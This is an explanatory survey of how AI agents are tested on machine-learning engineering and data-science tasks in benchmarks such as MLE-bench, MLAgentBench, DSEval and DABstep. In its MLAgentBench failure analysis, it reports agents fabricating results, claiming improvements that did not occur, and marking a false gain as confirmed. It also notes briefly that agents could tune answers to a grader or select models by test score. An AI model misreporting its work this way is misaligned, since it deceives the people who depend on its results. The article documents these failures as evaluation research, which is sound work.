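# Testing AI agents on data science and machine-learning engineering in working computer environments

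## What it means to test an agent in a workspace

Machine-learning engineering is turning a dataset and a goal into a trained model that predicts well on new data. Data science overlaps with it and includes cleaning and analyzing data more generally. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how well AI agents do both. An agent here is a language model inside a program that gives it instructions, runs the code it writes and returns the output, so the model can use the result to try again. The program is called the *harness* (older papers say "scaffold"), and the language model is called the *backbone*. The main benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, are MLAgentBench, DSEval, ScienceAgentBench and MLE-bench. All four put the agent in a *workspace*, which is a computer environment with files, tools for running code, hardware and a time limit.

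In a simpler coding test, a model writes one requested function once, and a test program takes seconds to compare the function's outputs with the right ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that this does not carry over to machine learning, because there is no right output to compare with. The quality of a solution is its score on data it has never seen. Someone has to run the training code, possibly for hours, to estimate that score, and then change the code and run it again to improve it.

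An agent in a workspace can recover from mistakes. An agent that gets a file name wrong loses only a few seconds if it reads the error message and fixes the name. But a good model can earn no credit because it finishes training ten minutes after the deadline or because its predictions end up in the wrong folder. The score therefore reflects both the agent's modelling and how well it manages files and time.

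### The parts of a workspace

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 competitions from the website Kaggle into workspace tasks, and its setup has all the usual parts.

An agent in MLE-bench starts with two sets of instructions. One covers the whole benchmark, and the other is the competition's own description, in a text file next to the data. They can conflict because Kaggle competitions use many submission formats, while MLE-bench accepts only a CSV file (a plain-text table with commas between the columns) at one exact path. The general instructions take priority, so an agent that follows the competition's description instead may get no score.

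The data folder holds training examples with answers and test examples without them. It usually also holds a sample submission, a dummy file in the right format. The benchmark's makers can make mistakes in preparing these files. The *MLE-Bench* code repository lists known faults, including a chemistry competition where the structures of the test molecules are missing and a medical-imaging competition where the sample submission lacks columns. An agent may do badly on those tasks because of the faults rather than any mistake of its own.

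The files sit in a *container*, an isolated software environment that gives every run the same files and packages. Containers are usually made with the program Docker. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *MLE-bench*, in Inspect Evals, creates its containers from a template of about 25 GB, which takes around half an hour to build.

Workspaces also have rules about the network and outside help. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to look at other people's solutions, many of which are on Kaggle or GitHub, or to call another language model for help. The predictions must come from a model that the agent trained or ran, so it may not label the test examples by hand. They let developers decide whether to give an agent internet access and only ask them to report the choice. Other workspaces are stricter in some ways. The instructions in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering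 Agents* (2026) allow only preinstalled libraries, so an agent has to work around any package that is missing.

Chan and colleagues gave each run 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of main memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. The repository recommends these resources but doesn't require them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) instead used an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, and a third as much main memory. Two published scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from quite different machines.

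An agent can easily waste much of its allotted time on a few long program runs. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, ran a small open model for eight hours per attempt on 17 MLE-bench tasks. Only 2.8% of its program runs hit the time limit for a single execution, but those runs used half of all the execution time.

The agent's final output is its *submission*, which in Kaggle-style tasks is a table of predictions. A separate grading program compares it with labels that the agent is not supposed to see. During the run, an MLE-bench agent can use a checker any number of times to find out whether its file's format is valid, but the checker doesn't give a score. The training sandbox just mentioned has a tool that grades the submission on request. This makes sense for training, where the agent needs a signal to learn from, but in a test it would let the agent adjust its answers to the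 grader.

### Scripts, shells and notebooks

What an agent can find out, and what it can ruin, depends on how it acts on the workspace.

In the most restricted arrangement, the model writes and revises whole scripts, and the harness does everything else. In the version Brilliantov and colleagues built, the harness gives the model a prompt containing the task description and an overview of the data: a directory tree, column statistics for tables, and the first lines of text files. The model replies with one complete program. If the program crashes or produces no valid submission, the harness returns a shortened copy of the output and a note on whether the program failed by itself or the system killed it for using too much memory. The model must then send the full corrected script. The model never inspects files itself, so if the overview doesn't mention that some images are corrupt, the first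 sign of the problem is a crash.

A shell, a text interface for typing commands to a computer, removes that restriction. In the other arrangement that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, the model can read, write and edit files and run commands. It can list a folder, open one image, check how much memory is free, or try ten lines of code on a hundred examples before starting a long job. Giving the model this access had a larger effect than any other change they measured. But a careless command can overwrite the data or fill the disk, and one that uses up the memory can crash the whole run. The researchers allowed only commands from a short list and added a watchdog, a background program that kills a command shortly before the machine runs out of memory.

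Giving an agent more freedom to look around also increases the risk that it will fill the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Chan and colleagues saw one of their agents repeatedly open files thousands of lines long until the contents filled the window.

A notebook is a document made of short blocks of code called cells. A process called a *kernel* runs the cells and keeps their variables in memory, so the agent can load a table in one cell and use it in another an hour later. When a cell fails, the variables from earlier cells are normally still there. But the failed cell may have done part of its work first, and running it again repeats that part. For example, if a cell divides every pixel by 255 and then fails, rerunning it divides the pixels a second time, which gives wrong values without raising an error. If the kernel itself stops, everything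 in memory is lost.

Suppose a program trains a model for forty minutes and then crashes on its last line because the agent misspelled a column name while writing out the predictions. In a script that saved nothing, the model is lost and training has to be repeated. An agent with a shell can have the same problem, but it can easily avoid it by keeping training and prediction in separate files, saving the model in between, and trying the last step on a few rows first. In a notebook, the model is still in memory and the repair takes seconds. However, the notebook's saved cells may not reproduce the result, for example if the agent ran them out of order or deleted one that mattered.

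### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so machine-learning engineers divide their data. They fit the model on the *training data*. They keep back some labelled examples as *validation data* and use the score on these, the *validation score*, to choose between candidate models. The *test data* are used only at the end, and the benchmark's result is based on the score on these, the *test score*. The more candidates an agent compares on the same validation data, the more likely it is that the best validation score is partly due to luck, so that score tends to be a little too high.

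A random split of the labelled data can make a task look easier than it is. Jin and colleagues give the example of a competition in which the model must predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, and the test data contain rules that are absent from the training data. A random split would put every rule on both sides. The agent in their example instead held out one rule at a time, trained on the others and averaged the results. It then retrained on all the labelled data and wrote its predictions.

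Kaggle runs contests that use the same division. A company or research group posts a problem, a dataset and a metric, often with prize money. Teams download labelled training data and unlabelled test data, then upload their predictions, in many competitions up to five times a day. Kaggle scores each upload on one part of the test data and shows the result on a *public leaderboard*. Scores on the rest determine the *private leaderboard*, which stays hidden until the competition closes and then sets the final ranking and the bronze, silver and gold medals for the top teams. A team that keeps adjusting its model to the public score can rise on the public leaderboard and then drop on the private one. Chan and colleagues found signs of this in old submissions, so they compare agents with the private leaderboard.

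The comparison with humans is still loose. When Kaggle keeps the test labels secret after a competition ends, as it often does, Chan and colleagues make a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They checked that the sample submissions score about the same on the old and new test sets, but the agent still trains on fewer examples than the human teams had and is scored on different ones. It also has no public leaderboard to consult, only the format checker, but it has newer methods and software than most of the original entrants had.

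### One task from start to grade

The aerial-cactus-identification competition is among the easiest in MLE-bench. The task is to predict whether an aerial photograph contains a columnar cactus. The photographs are 32 by 32 pixels and come from a Mexican project on automatic surveillance of protected areas, according to a description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The dataset is about 25 MB. The run below is an illustration that uses the benchmark's real rules and limits.

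The agent first reads the description and finds the metric, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every image with a cactus is paired with every image without one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the cactus image has the higher prediction, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A run can already go wrong at this stage if the agent stops too soon. Two of the three harnesses that Chan and colleagues tried sometimes ended their runs within the first few minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours.

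Next the agent inspects the files and finds a table of image names and labels, compressed archives of the images, and a sample submission. Kaggle's original training set had 17,500 labelled images. MLE-bench moves about 19% of them into its new test set, which leaves the agent about 14,200. The agent only needs to print the first five lines of the table, and printing all of it would take up too much of its context window.

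The agent sets aside a fifth of the labelled images, about 2,800, as validation data. Roughly three quarters of the images contain a cactus, so it keeps that proportion in both the training and validation sets. It then writes a script to train a small convolutional neural network, a kind of model that passes learned filters over an image. The modelling is simple enough for coursework. Mayaud and Bouchy reached 99% accuracy and an AUC of 1.0 with a small network of their own design in *Aerial Cactus Identification*, a course report from the French engineering school EURECOM.

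The script crashes because it looks for the images in a folder that won't exist until the archives are unpacked. The agent reads the error, lists the folder, unpacks the files and starts again. Crashes like this are routine, at least for weaker models, and do no lasting harm if the agent finds the cause in time. Ko and colleagues collected 497,056 programs that five open models, with between 4 and 122 billion parameters, wrote for 17 MLE-bench tasks including this one. Of these, 52.3% crashed and another 7.0% ran out of time or stopped on an interrupt. Many of the errors had little to do with machine learning. Undefined variables caused 9.8% of the crashes, invalid Python syntax 8.2% and missing files 4.0%. The figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, since two fifths of the programs were attempts to repair an earlier one, and a bug that remains after a repair is counted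 again.

On the second try, the network trains in minutes and its validation score is close to 1. With larger datasets, training can run out of memory or time. Chan and colleagues saw agents run commands that overloaded the memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early. The agents also rarely considered how long their code would take.

The agent now has to write one row per test image, with the image's name and a prediction. Ko and colleagues recorded files with missing names and files with the wrong number of rows. The format checker is meant to catch such errors, but it helps only if the agent uses it. In the 2024 runs of Chan and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o with their best harness submitted a file in 70.7% of attempts and a valid one in 54.9%.

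Some mistakes would pass the checker but lower the score. If the agent computes its predictions in one order and pastes them next to names in another, the AUC drops to about 0.5. Rounding is harder to notice. A network that is right on 99% of the images in each class gets an AUC of 0.99 if the agent writes its answers as zeros and ones. The same network's unrounded probabilities can score almost 1, because most of the images it gets wrong are near the borderline and still rank correctly against nearly all images in the other class.

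When the run ends, the grader computes the AUC on the roughly 3,300 hidden labels and looks up where that score would have placed among the 1,221 teams on the private leaderboard. Because 150 of those teams had a perfect score of 1, an AUC of 0.99 would rank 151st at best.

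## MLAgentBench: improving a working script

The agent in the cactus example started with data and a description and had to write everything else. In most MLAgentBench tasks, the agent also gets a script, usually called train.py, that already trains a model and writes a submission. The agent's job is to improve the result. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the benchmark and reports tests of GPT-4 and Claude-1. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of seven models. All the scores below come from these two papers and are now dated. The step-by-step accounts of what agents did come from the 2023 paper.

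### Thirteen tasks and their baselines

The *baseline* is the score that an agent has to beat. In nine of the tasks it comes from running the supplied code unchanged.

| Task | What the agent has to improve or build | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| cifar10 | Sorting small photographs into ten classes | Supplied model |
| imdb | Telling positive film reviews from negative ones | Random guessing |
| ogbn-arxiv | Predicting the subject of papers in a citation network | Supplied model |
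| house-price | Predicting house prices from a table | Random guessing |
| spaceship-titanic | Classifying the passengers in a table | Random guessing |
| parkinsons-disease | Forecasting the progress of Parkinson's disease | Supplied model |
| fathomnet | Classifying underwater images | Random guessing |
| feedback | Scoring essays by English learners | Supplied model |
| identify-contrails | Marking aircraft condensation trails in images | Supplied model |
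| CLRS | Training a model to imitate classic algorithms | Supplied model |
| BabyLM | Training a language model on about 10 million words | Supplied model |
| llama-inference | Making a language model generate text faster | Original running time |
| vectorization | Speeding up an image model written with slow loops | Original running time |

The benchmark's main idea is to have agents improve a working script, but the four tasks with random guessing as the baseline are exceptions. Their supplied code does not run by itself, so the agent has to write most of the solution. In imdb, for example, the task is to fine-tune BERT, an older pretrained language model, and the baseline accuracy is 0.5.

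The grading also varies. For most tasks a script scores a file of predictions, but for CLRS and BabyLM it scores the trained model the agent saved. For the last two tasks in the table, it times the code. The 2023 version had two more tasks, in which the agent had to write tools for reviewing literature and generating bibliographies, but no run completed either.

According to the *MLAgentBench* code repository, each task has a folder that the agent sees and a hidden folder with the scripts for preparing data and grading. *MLR-Copilot*, another research-agent project, from du-lab, has what looks like a copy of the CIFAR-10 task, and the scripts folder in that copy also holds the task statement and a list of read-only files.

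### What the agent can do

At the start of a run, the benchmark copies the task's files into a fresh workspace. The agent sends one action at a time and gets text back. It can list a folder, undo an edit, execute a Python script, or read, write, copy or edit a file. Declaring a final answer ends the run. The benchmark saves a snapshot of the workspace after every action, so researchers can see which edits helped or broke the code.

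Runs also end when they reach a limit on time or the number of actions. In 2023 Huang and colleagues allowed 50 actions with Claude-1 but 30 with GPT-4, because calls to GPT-4 were expensive. The task files include everything the agent needs, so it has no reason to browse the internet, and it is instructed not to install packages.

Huang and colleagues also wrote their own agent. At each step, its harness sends the model the list of actions, the task, some general advice and a record of recent steps. The model must reply under fixed headings, starting with a reflection on the last output and the cause of any error. It then copies out its research plan, marking what it has done and what it found. Under "Fact Check", it labels each new claim in the plan as either confirmed by the last output or a guess. Finally, it explains its next move and names an action.

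The model rewrites the plan at every step, so the plan also works as a memory. The full agent has a second memory, the research log, where the harness adds a short summary of each step. The harness later retrieves relevant parts of the log and puts them in the prompt next to the most recent steps. This saves space in the context window, which was small in 2023 models.

To edit a script, the agent describes the change in words and gives a name for the new file. A separate call to a language model rewrites the script. The agent gets back a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added, which it is supposed to check. For the large code bases of CLRS and BabyLM, the agent can limit the edit to a range of lines.

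### A run on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues published a run in which Claude-1 worked on the photograph task without the research log. It had to improve the supplied model's performance by more than 10%, with at most ten *epochs*, or passes through the training data.

The agent listed the files, read the 106-line script and ran it unchanged. After five epochs, the small convolutional network had a test accuracy of 52.53%. The agent then raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which made each training step move the model's parameters further. Accuracy fell to 9.99%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Next the agent added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation, and accuracy was 49.34%. Finally, it increased the number of filters in the two convolutional layers from 6 and 16 to 32 and 64, and accuracy rose to 64.31%.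 The agent saved this last model's predictions and finished.

The run succeeded although the agent did very little diagnosis. The original network scored 56.22% on its training images, only a few points above its test accuracy, so it was hardly memorising them, which is the problem dropout is meant to fix. A training accuracy that low suggests that the network is too small or hasn't trained for long enough. The agent did enlarge the network, but only as the third item on a list it had written before opening the script, and it never used the five extra epochs it was allowed.

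The training script also prints the accuracy on the test images after every epoch, so the agent chose its final network by test score. The task hides the grading script from the agent but not the test labels. With 10,000 test images, picking the best of three networks this way would probably inflate the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the agent's gain was almost twelve.

### The 10% rule

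A run counts as a success if its score at the last step is more than 10% better than the average baseline score, *b*. The score must be above 1.1 × *b* if higher is better, or below 0.9 × *b* if lower is better. Only the last step counts, so an agent that finds a good solution and then overwrites it with a bad one fails.

The agent needs an accuracy above 0.66 if the baseline accuracy is 0.60, or an error rate below 0.54 if the baseline error rate is 0.60. Both thresholds are 0.06 from the baseline, but the second baseline model has an accuracy of only 0.40.

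The choice of metric can determine whether an agent succeeds, even when the model's predictions are the same. A model with an accuracy of 0.60 has an error rate of 0.40. If the benchmark uses error, the agent has to bring it below 0.36, which means an accuracy above 0.64. An agent that raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 therefore succeeds if the benchmark uses error but fails if it uses accuracy.

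A baseline accuracy of *a* requires a gain of 0.1 × *a* under the accuracy rule and 0.1 × (1 − *a*) under the error rule. The two gains are equal at a baseline of 0.5. Above that, the accuracy rule is stricter, and no agent can meet it once the baseline exceeds about 0.91, because the required accuracy would be greater than 1. From a baseline of 0.95, for example, the accuracy rule requires 1.045, while the error rule requires just over 0.955. Below 0.5, the error rule is stricter. From a baseline of 0.10, it requires a gain of nine percentage points, while the accuracy rule requires one.

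Other metrics have the same problem. A 10% cut in mean squared error is only about a 5% cut in its square root, an equally common measure of the same errors. A 10% cut in running time can be very easy to achieve, because replacing slow loops with operations on whole arrays often makes code many times faster. An average success rate over the thirteen tasks therefore combines success thresholds of quite different difficulty.

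At least on CIFAR-10, the rule has the advantage of requiring a gain, about five points, that is well above the variation between runs. The unchanged script scored 52.53% in one published run and 51.80% in another, a difference of less than one point.

An agent also has to know whether higher or lower scores are better. While developing the benchmark, Huang and colleagues saw an agent on the Parkinson's task raise its score from 61.40 to 76.16 and report an improvement. The metric was SMAPE, a measure of percentage error, so the agent had made the forecasts worse. The researchers treated this as a fault in the task description, which left out that lower scores were better.

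### Results by task and model

In 2023 the agent with GPT-4 did best on almost every task. On ogbn-arxiv it succeeded almost 90% of the time, with an average improvement of 48.18%. If the metric is accuracy, which can't exceed 1, the supplied model must have scored below 0.68, leaving plenty of room for improvement. On the recent Kaggle challenges and BabyLM, success rates were between 0 and 30%, and GPT-4 never succeeded on BabyLM. Claude-1 generally did worse than GPT-4 but did better on house-price.

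The GPT-4 figures come from eight runs per task, against 25 for Claude-1. "Almost 90%" is consistent with seven successes out of eight. Zero out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail all eight runs about 6% of the time.

The harness also affected results. With Claude-1 as the backbone, the researchers' agent had a much higher success rate than two existing general-purpose agents, AutoGPT and one from the LangChain framework, on five tasks, including cifar10 and house-price. On most of the other tasks, all the Claude-1 agents had success rates close to zero. The research log seemed to help on harder tasks, but it made results worse on the three most familiar ones, cifar10, imdb and ogbn-arxiv. On cifar10, Claude-1 without the log could even beat GPT-4 with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long history distracts the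 model on simple tasks, and they saw agents with the log attempt bigger changes and get stuck debugging them.

For the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues compared Claude 1.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, at 37.5%. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges.

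One explanation for this contrast is that the models had read about the older datasets in training. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and public code for it is widely available. The four Kaggle challenges had opened only two to ten months before the first tests, and Huang and colleagues included them to see how agents handle unfamiliar problems. But the newer tasks are also harder in other ways, with more awkward data and less agreement on good methods, so the comparison can't separate memory from difficulty. Weak baselines on the older tasks explain at most part of the contrast, because agents rarely passed the recent fathomnet task even though its baseline is also random guessing.

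The newest model in MLAgentBench's published results is Claude 3 Opus, which dates from March 2024, and the benchmark no longer seems to be a standard test for new models. Researchers kept using its agent for longer than its tasks. Chan and colleagues ran the agent on MLE-bench under the name MLAB, and it won medals in only 0.8% of attempts with GPT-4o. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) paired it with newer models on research problems.

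### How runs failed and what they cost

To find out why agents failed, Huang and colleagues read the records of the CIFAR-10 runs and sorted most of them by hand, because a language model had proved unreliable. In 40% of the Claude-1 runs, the agent attempted a complicated edit and never got the code working again, usually because of mismatched array shapes, wrong variable names or bad indentation. In another 20%, it made up results or claimed an improvement that hadn't happened. Other runs failed because the prompt outgrew the context window or because the agent began with a bad plan and couldn't recover. GPT-4 rarely made up results or got stuck debugging, so bad plans accounted for a larger share of its failures.

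The fact-checking step caught some false claims but not all. In one run, the agent's plan listed a baseline of 51.80%. The agent then got 26.35% with a higher learning rate, declared this a 10% improvement and marked the claim as confirmed. It had seen 26.35% in the output but had not compared it with the baseline.

A run on one task cost a few dollars. Most of the tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) were prompts, which the harness resent with much the same content at every step. GPT-4 used the fewest tokens because it finished early, although it took more clock time. The paper reports that it saved 119.1% of tokens, which can't be right; perhaps the other agents used 119.1% more. Failed runs add to the cost of each success. At an assumed $3 per run, a success costs $8 on average if 37.5% of runs succeed, and $30 if 10% do.

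### What a supplied baseline tests

Because the agent starts with a working script, it doesn't need to work out how to load the images or format the predictions. A failure is therefore more likely to come from how it ran its experiments, such as not measuring the starting point, changing several things at once or misreading the results. Engineers, too, often work on code that someone else wrote. The script also gives the agent a valid submission to fall back on.

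But the person who wrote the baseline has already made many of the important decisions. The CIFAR-10 agent never had to choose a type of model, decide how to divide the data or discover that the images were in an unopened archive. The baseline's quality also sets the difficulty. If the script has an obvious weakness, such as a network with six filters in its first layer, an agent can pass by trying a list of standard changes. With a well-tuned script, the agent would have to diagnose what limits performance, but a 10% gain might be impossible.

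## DSEval: analysis sessions in a notebook

*Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSEval, a benchmark that grades an agent on every request in a notebook session and checks what its code did to the data in memory. People who use an agent for data analysis usually make a series of requests, such as loading a table, cleaning it and calculating an average, and each request uses what the earlier ones left in the notebook. MLAgentBench grades only the end of a run, so an agent can damage its files without losing marks if it repairs them in time.

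### Requests that depend on earlier ones

One of DSEval's sessions uses a table of patients, their symptoms and their test outcomes. The user first asks for the number of positive and negative outcomes. The user then asks the agent to duplicate random rows from the smaller group until both groups are the same size, and to save the result as `disease_balanced`. Next, the agent must convert the yes/no columns of "the dataset" to ones and zeros, and finally split the data into training and test sets under four given variable names.

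Zhang and colleagues call it a session dependency when a request needs a variable from an earlier one. If an agent saves the balanced table under another name, for example, the later requests lack the variable they need. A semantic dependency is when the user's words make sense only in light of an earlier request, so an agent that sees only the third request can't know which table to convert. In DSEval's linked sessions, a request depends on about two earlier ones on average, and the longest chain has ten dependencies.

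The fixed sequence also means that agents have to solve the overall task by following set steps, as the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) explains. DSEval therefore tests how well an agent carries out an analysis that someone else designed, including the designer's mistakes. The patient session duplicates rows before it divides the data, so copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate a model's test score. The agent passes by doing what the user asked and gets no credit for pointing out the problem.

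### How DSEval grades one request

Before each request, DSEval normally puts the notebook session into the state it would be in if the agent had answered every earlier request correctly. The harness receives the user's request and access to the session, then selects which variables and earlier code to describe in the model's prompt.

The model writes code, the session runs it, and DSEval compares the result with that of its own reference code for the same request. The problem's author can also restrict the run. In a problem about population density, for example, the code must finish within half a second and may not use a table that DSEval holds back for testing.

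DSEval next looks at the output, which in a notebook is normally the value of the last line in the cell. Finally it looks at the variables the code left behind. These are the main checks, which Zhang and colleagues call validators:

| Validator | When the answer fails | Problems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The code stops with an error | 825 |
| Intact | The code changes variables it should have left alone | 825 |
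| Return value | The output differs from the reference output | 796 |
| Variables | The code doesn't create or change a variable as the user asked | 276 |
| Unit test | A function the agent wrote gives a wrong result on a test case | 136 |
| Model | A model the agent trained misses the required standard | 26 |

The validators have to allow for several correct answers. Some ignore the order of rows, and others accept small numerical differences. Zhang and colleagues also tried to write requests with only one possible result, which is why the patient session specifies the random seed for duplicating rows.

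Together, the Variables and Intact checks catch an agent that leaves a table unchanged when the user asks for it to be converted in place, or that changes the table when the user only asks a question about it.

### A right answer that damages the session

Suppose a session holds a table called `temps` with four daily temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit: 68, 77, 86 and 95. The user asks for the mean in Celsius, and the agent runs this code:

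```python
temps["reading"] = (temps["reading"] - 32) * 5 / 9
temps["reading"].mean()
```

The notebook shows 27.5, which is correct. But the first line has replaced the original readings with 20, 25, 30 and 35, and the column's name gives no hint of the change. If the user now asks how many days were warmer than 80 °F, the obvious code is:

```python
(temps["reading"] > 80).sum()
```

It returns 0, although the right answer is 2. No error message appears, and each piece of code looks reasonable by itself. The agent could have avoided the problem by calculating the mean without storing the converted values:

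```python
((temps["reading"] - 32) * 5 / 9).mean()
```

A benchmark that compared only outputs would pass the first answer. DSEval fails it as an *intact violation*.

Adding a column can also cause errors later. In an example from DSEval's catalogue of errors, the user asks for the most dangerous decade to live in the United States, and the agent adds a column of total crimes to the original table. If the user later asks for the sum of all the columns, the code will count every crime twice.

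The check covers variables in the kernel's memory. None of the published validators checks files on disk, so an agent could overwrite the original data file without failing the request.

### Four problem sets, written with help from GPT-4

DSEval has 825 problems in four sets. The difficulty figure is a count of function calls, expressions, conditions and loops in the reference code.

| Set | Source | Sessions | Problems | Average difficulty |
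|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Tutorial exercises for pandas, a Python library for tables | 21 | 187 | 17.3 |
| SO | Questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow | 202 | 202 | 16.1 |
| LeetCode | Interview-style problems from the website LeetCode | 40 | 40 | 56.0 |
| Kaggle | Popular Kaggle datasets and notebooks | 31 | 396 | 35.9 |

Only the Exercise and Kaggle sets have linked requests. Each problem in the other two sets is a separate session, so nothing can carry over from one request to the next.

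For the Kaggle set, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the description of a recent dataset and its most popular notebook. GPT-4 sketched a session, then wrote the requests, reference code and validator settings. People revised each session, and the finished sessions became examples for GPT-4 in later rounds.

The early drafts were repetitive, with far too many hypothesis tests, and left out necessary work such as cleaning the data. Better examples largely fixed both problems, but people still had to find and correct ambiguous requests and wrong reference answers. The whole process took about 20 hours of human work, which Zhang and colleagues estimate is a third of the time needed to write everything by hand.

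The LeetCode set gives some idea of how unreliable GPT-4's reference answers were. Zhang and colleagues submitted 38 of its solutions to LeetCode, which accepted 27. They corrected ten of the others and concluded that LeetCode had wrongly rejected the last one because of a faulty test case. The Kaggle problems had no outside check, so the accuracy of their reference answers depends on the human reviewers.

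### What the 2024 results showed

Zhang and colleagues first compared five harnesses, all running GPT-3.5. On the Kaggle set, a harness called CoML passed 59.8% of the problems, an open-source version of ChatGPT's Code Interpreter passed 42.4%, and the notebook extension Chapyter passed 34.1%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in CoML raised its pass rate only to 64.9%, so the choice of harness mattered more than the choice between these two models. CoML comes from a group that includes three of DSEval's authors, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

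Much of the difference in pass rates between the harnesses came from how they presented results. Chapyter's code often printed a result when DSEval expected the cell to return it, though a person reading the notebook would see the answer either way. When Zhang and colleagues ignored all presentation errors, Chapyter's pass rate rose to 55.3% and CoML's to 63.6%, narrowing the gap from 26 percentage points to 8.

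Other failures were more serious. Chapyter often referred to columns that didn't exist. The Code Interpreter version tended to modify existing variables, especially on the Stack Overflow problems. Zhang and colleagues also let CoML try to repair its failed answers on the Kaggle set. Crashes made up around half of the errors it could fix, but 41% of all crashes turned into some other error, such as a wrong result.

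Intact violations look rare in the results. Ignoring them raised CoML's pass rate on the Kaggle set by 1.3 points with GPT-3.5 and by 2.5 points with GPT-4. The true rate of damage is probably higher, because DSEval gives each failed answer only one label and uses "intact violation" only when nothing more serious is wrong. If the code damages a table and also returns a wrong number, the label is "wrong output". The Kaggle results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that more capable models are better at leaving data intact. About 4% of GPT-4's otherwise acceptable answers failed because of intact violations, compared with about 2% of GPT-3.5's.

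The pass rates so far all come from sessions that DSEval reset before every request. In a second setting, which Zhang and colleagues call *error propagation*, the agent's own variables stay in place, including any mistakes. In principle, this could lower pass rates sharply. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a request depends on ten earlier steps, the chance that all eleven are right is 57%.

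CoML's pass rate on the Kaggle set fell only from 59.8% to 56.8%. One likely reason is that many mistakes don't affect later requests. If an agent prints the wrong average, for example, its answer is wrong, but the table is unchanged for the next request.

Jupyter-AI, another notebook tool, did much worse without resets. On the Exercise set, the share of problems it passed fell from 78.6% with resets to 55.1% without them, while CoML's stayed at 78.6%. Jupyter-AI's prompts contain the earlier exchanges but no description of the variables now in memory, so they don't show the model that a table has changed or was never created.

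A separate experiment partly supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues removed the variable descriptions from CoML's prompts and left only the earlier code. On the Kaggle set, CoML's pass rate was then 53.8% with resets and 40.4% without them. With variable descriptions but no earlier code, the rates were 52.3% and 51.5%. On the Exercise set, however, CoML lost less than a point when it had only the earlier code, so missing variable descriptions can't be the whole reason for Jupyter-AI's fall there.

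Small differences in these results mean little, because repeated runs varied by up to about two points. Results varied more on the LeetCode set, which has only 40 problems, with GPT-4's pass rate ranging from 70% to 77.5%.

### DABstep: one question and a long manual

Later benchmarks mostly set harder analysis tasks and grade only the answer. *DSBench* (2024) includes 466 data-analysis tasks from ModelOff, a financial-modelling competition, with long descriptions and several related tables. The best agent at the time solved 34.12% of them.

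*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 questions taken from the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. The agent gets a table of more than 100,000 card transactions, a file of fee rules, and a manual that explains the terms. It can run Python in a kernel for as many steps as its harness allows, but the questions are independent.

A typical hard question is how a merchant's fees would change if the merchant moved to a different business category. The calculation is simple once the agent knows which rules apply, but the manual doesn't state some of the conditions explicitly. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the agent looks at the column names, writes sensible code and gets a number that looks plausible but is wrong.

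Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a short text or a list. The grading program ignores details such as currency signs and allows small rounding errors. It doesn't check the agent's variables, so the temperature code above would pass.

OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model Egg and colleagues tested in early 2025, correctly answered 76.39% of the 72 easy questions but only 14.55% of the 378 hard ones. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a similarly simple harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 37.04% of the hard questions, GPT-5 28.31% and the newer GPT-5.1 13.23%.

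GPT-5.1's low score may be less surprising than it looks. Egg and colleagues made the 378 hard questions from 23 core questions by changing details such as the merchant or the month. Each core question therefore accounts for about 16 hard questions, or more than four percentage points of the score, so a model that misreads three or four rules could lose 15 points.

Under the same design, developers can score higher by building the rules into the harness. Google Research's agent *DS-STAR* led the public leaderboard in September 2025 with 45.2%. By March 2026 an agent from the chipmaker NVIDIA was in first place, and NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) attributes the agent's success to reusable tools that it generates. The highest score, 95% (286 of 300 questions), comes from *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), in which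 an automatic search repeatedly revised an agent's instructions and tools. The search replaced a small database procedure with a large Python program that calculates fees and rankings, so the agent can often answer a question with one call to that program.

That program is useful, but the search developed it on the same pool of questions, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent would cope with an unfamiliar manual. Some answers are also now public. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* recovered 59 answers to hard questions from openly available sources. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts requests to validate new results, and a second version of the benchmark is coming.

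### DSGym: questions that don't need the data

DSGym runs several benchmarks, including DABstep, in a common environment. Each run gets its own container and notebook kernel. The agent can read the original data files but can't change them, which prevents a kind of damage that DSEval's validators miss. The agent can still damage the copy of a table in memory, and DSGym grades only what the agent submits.

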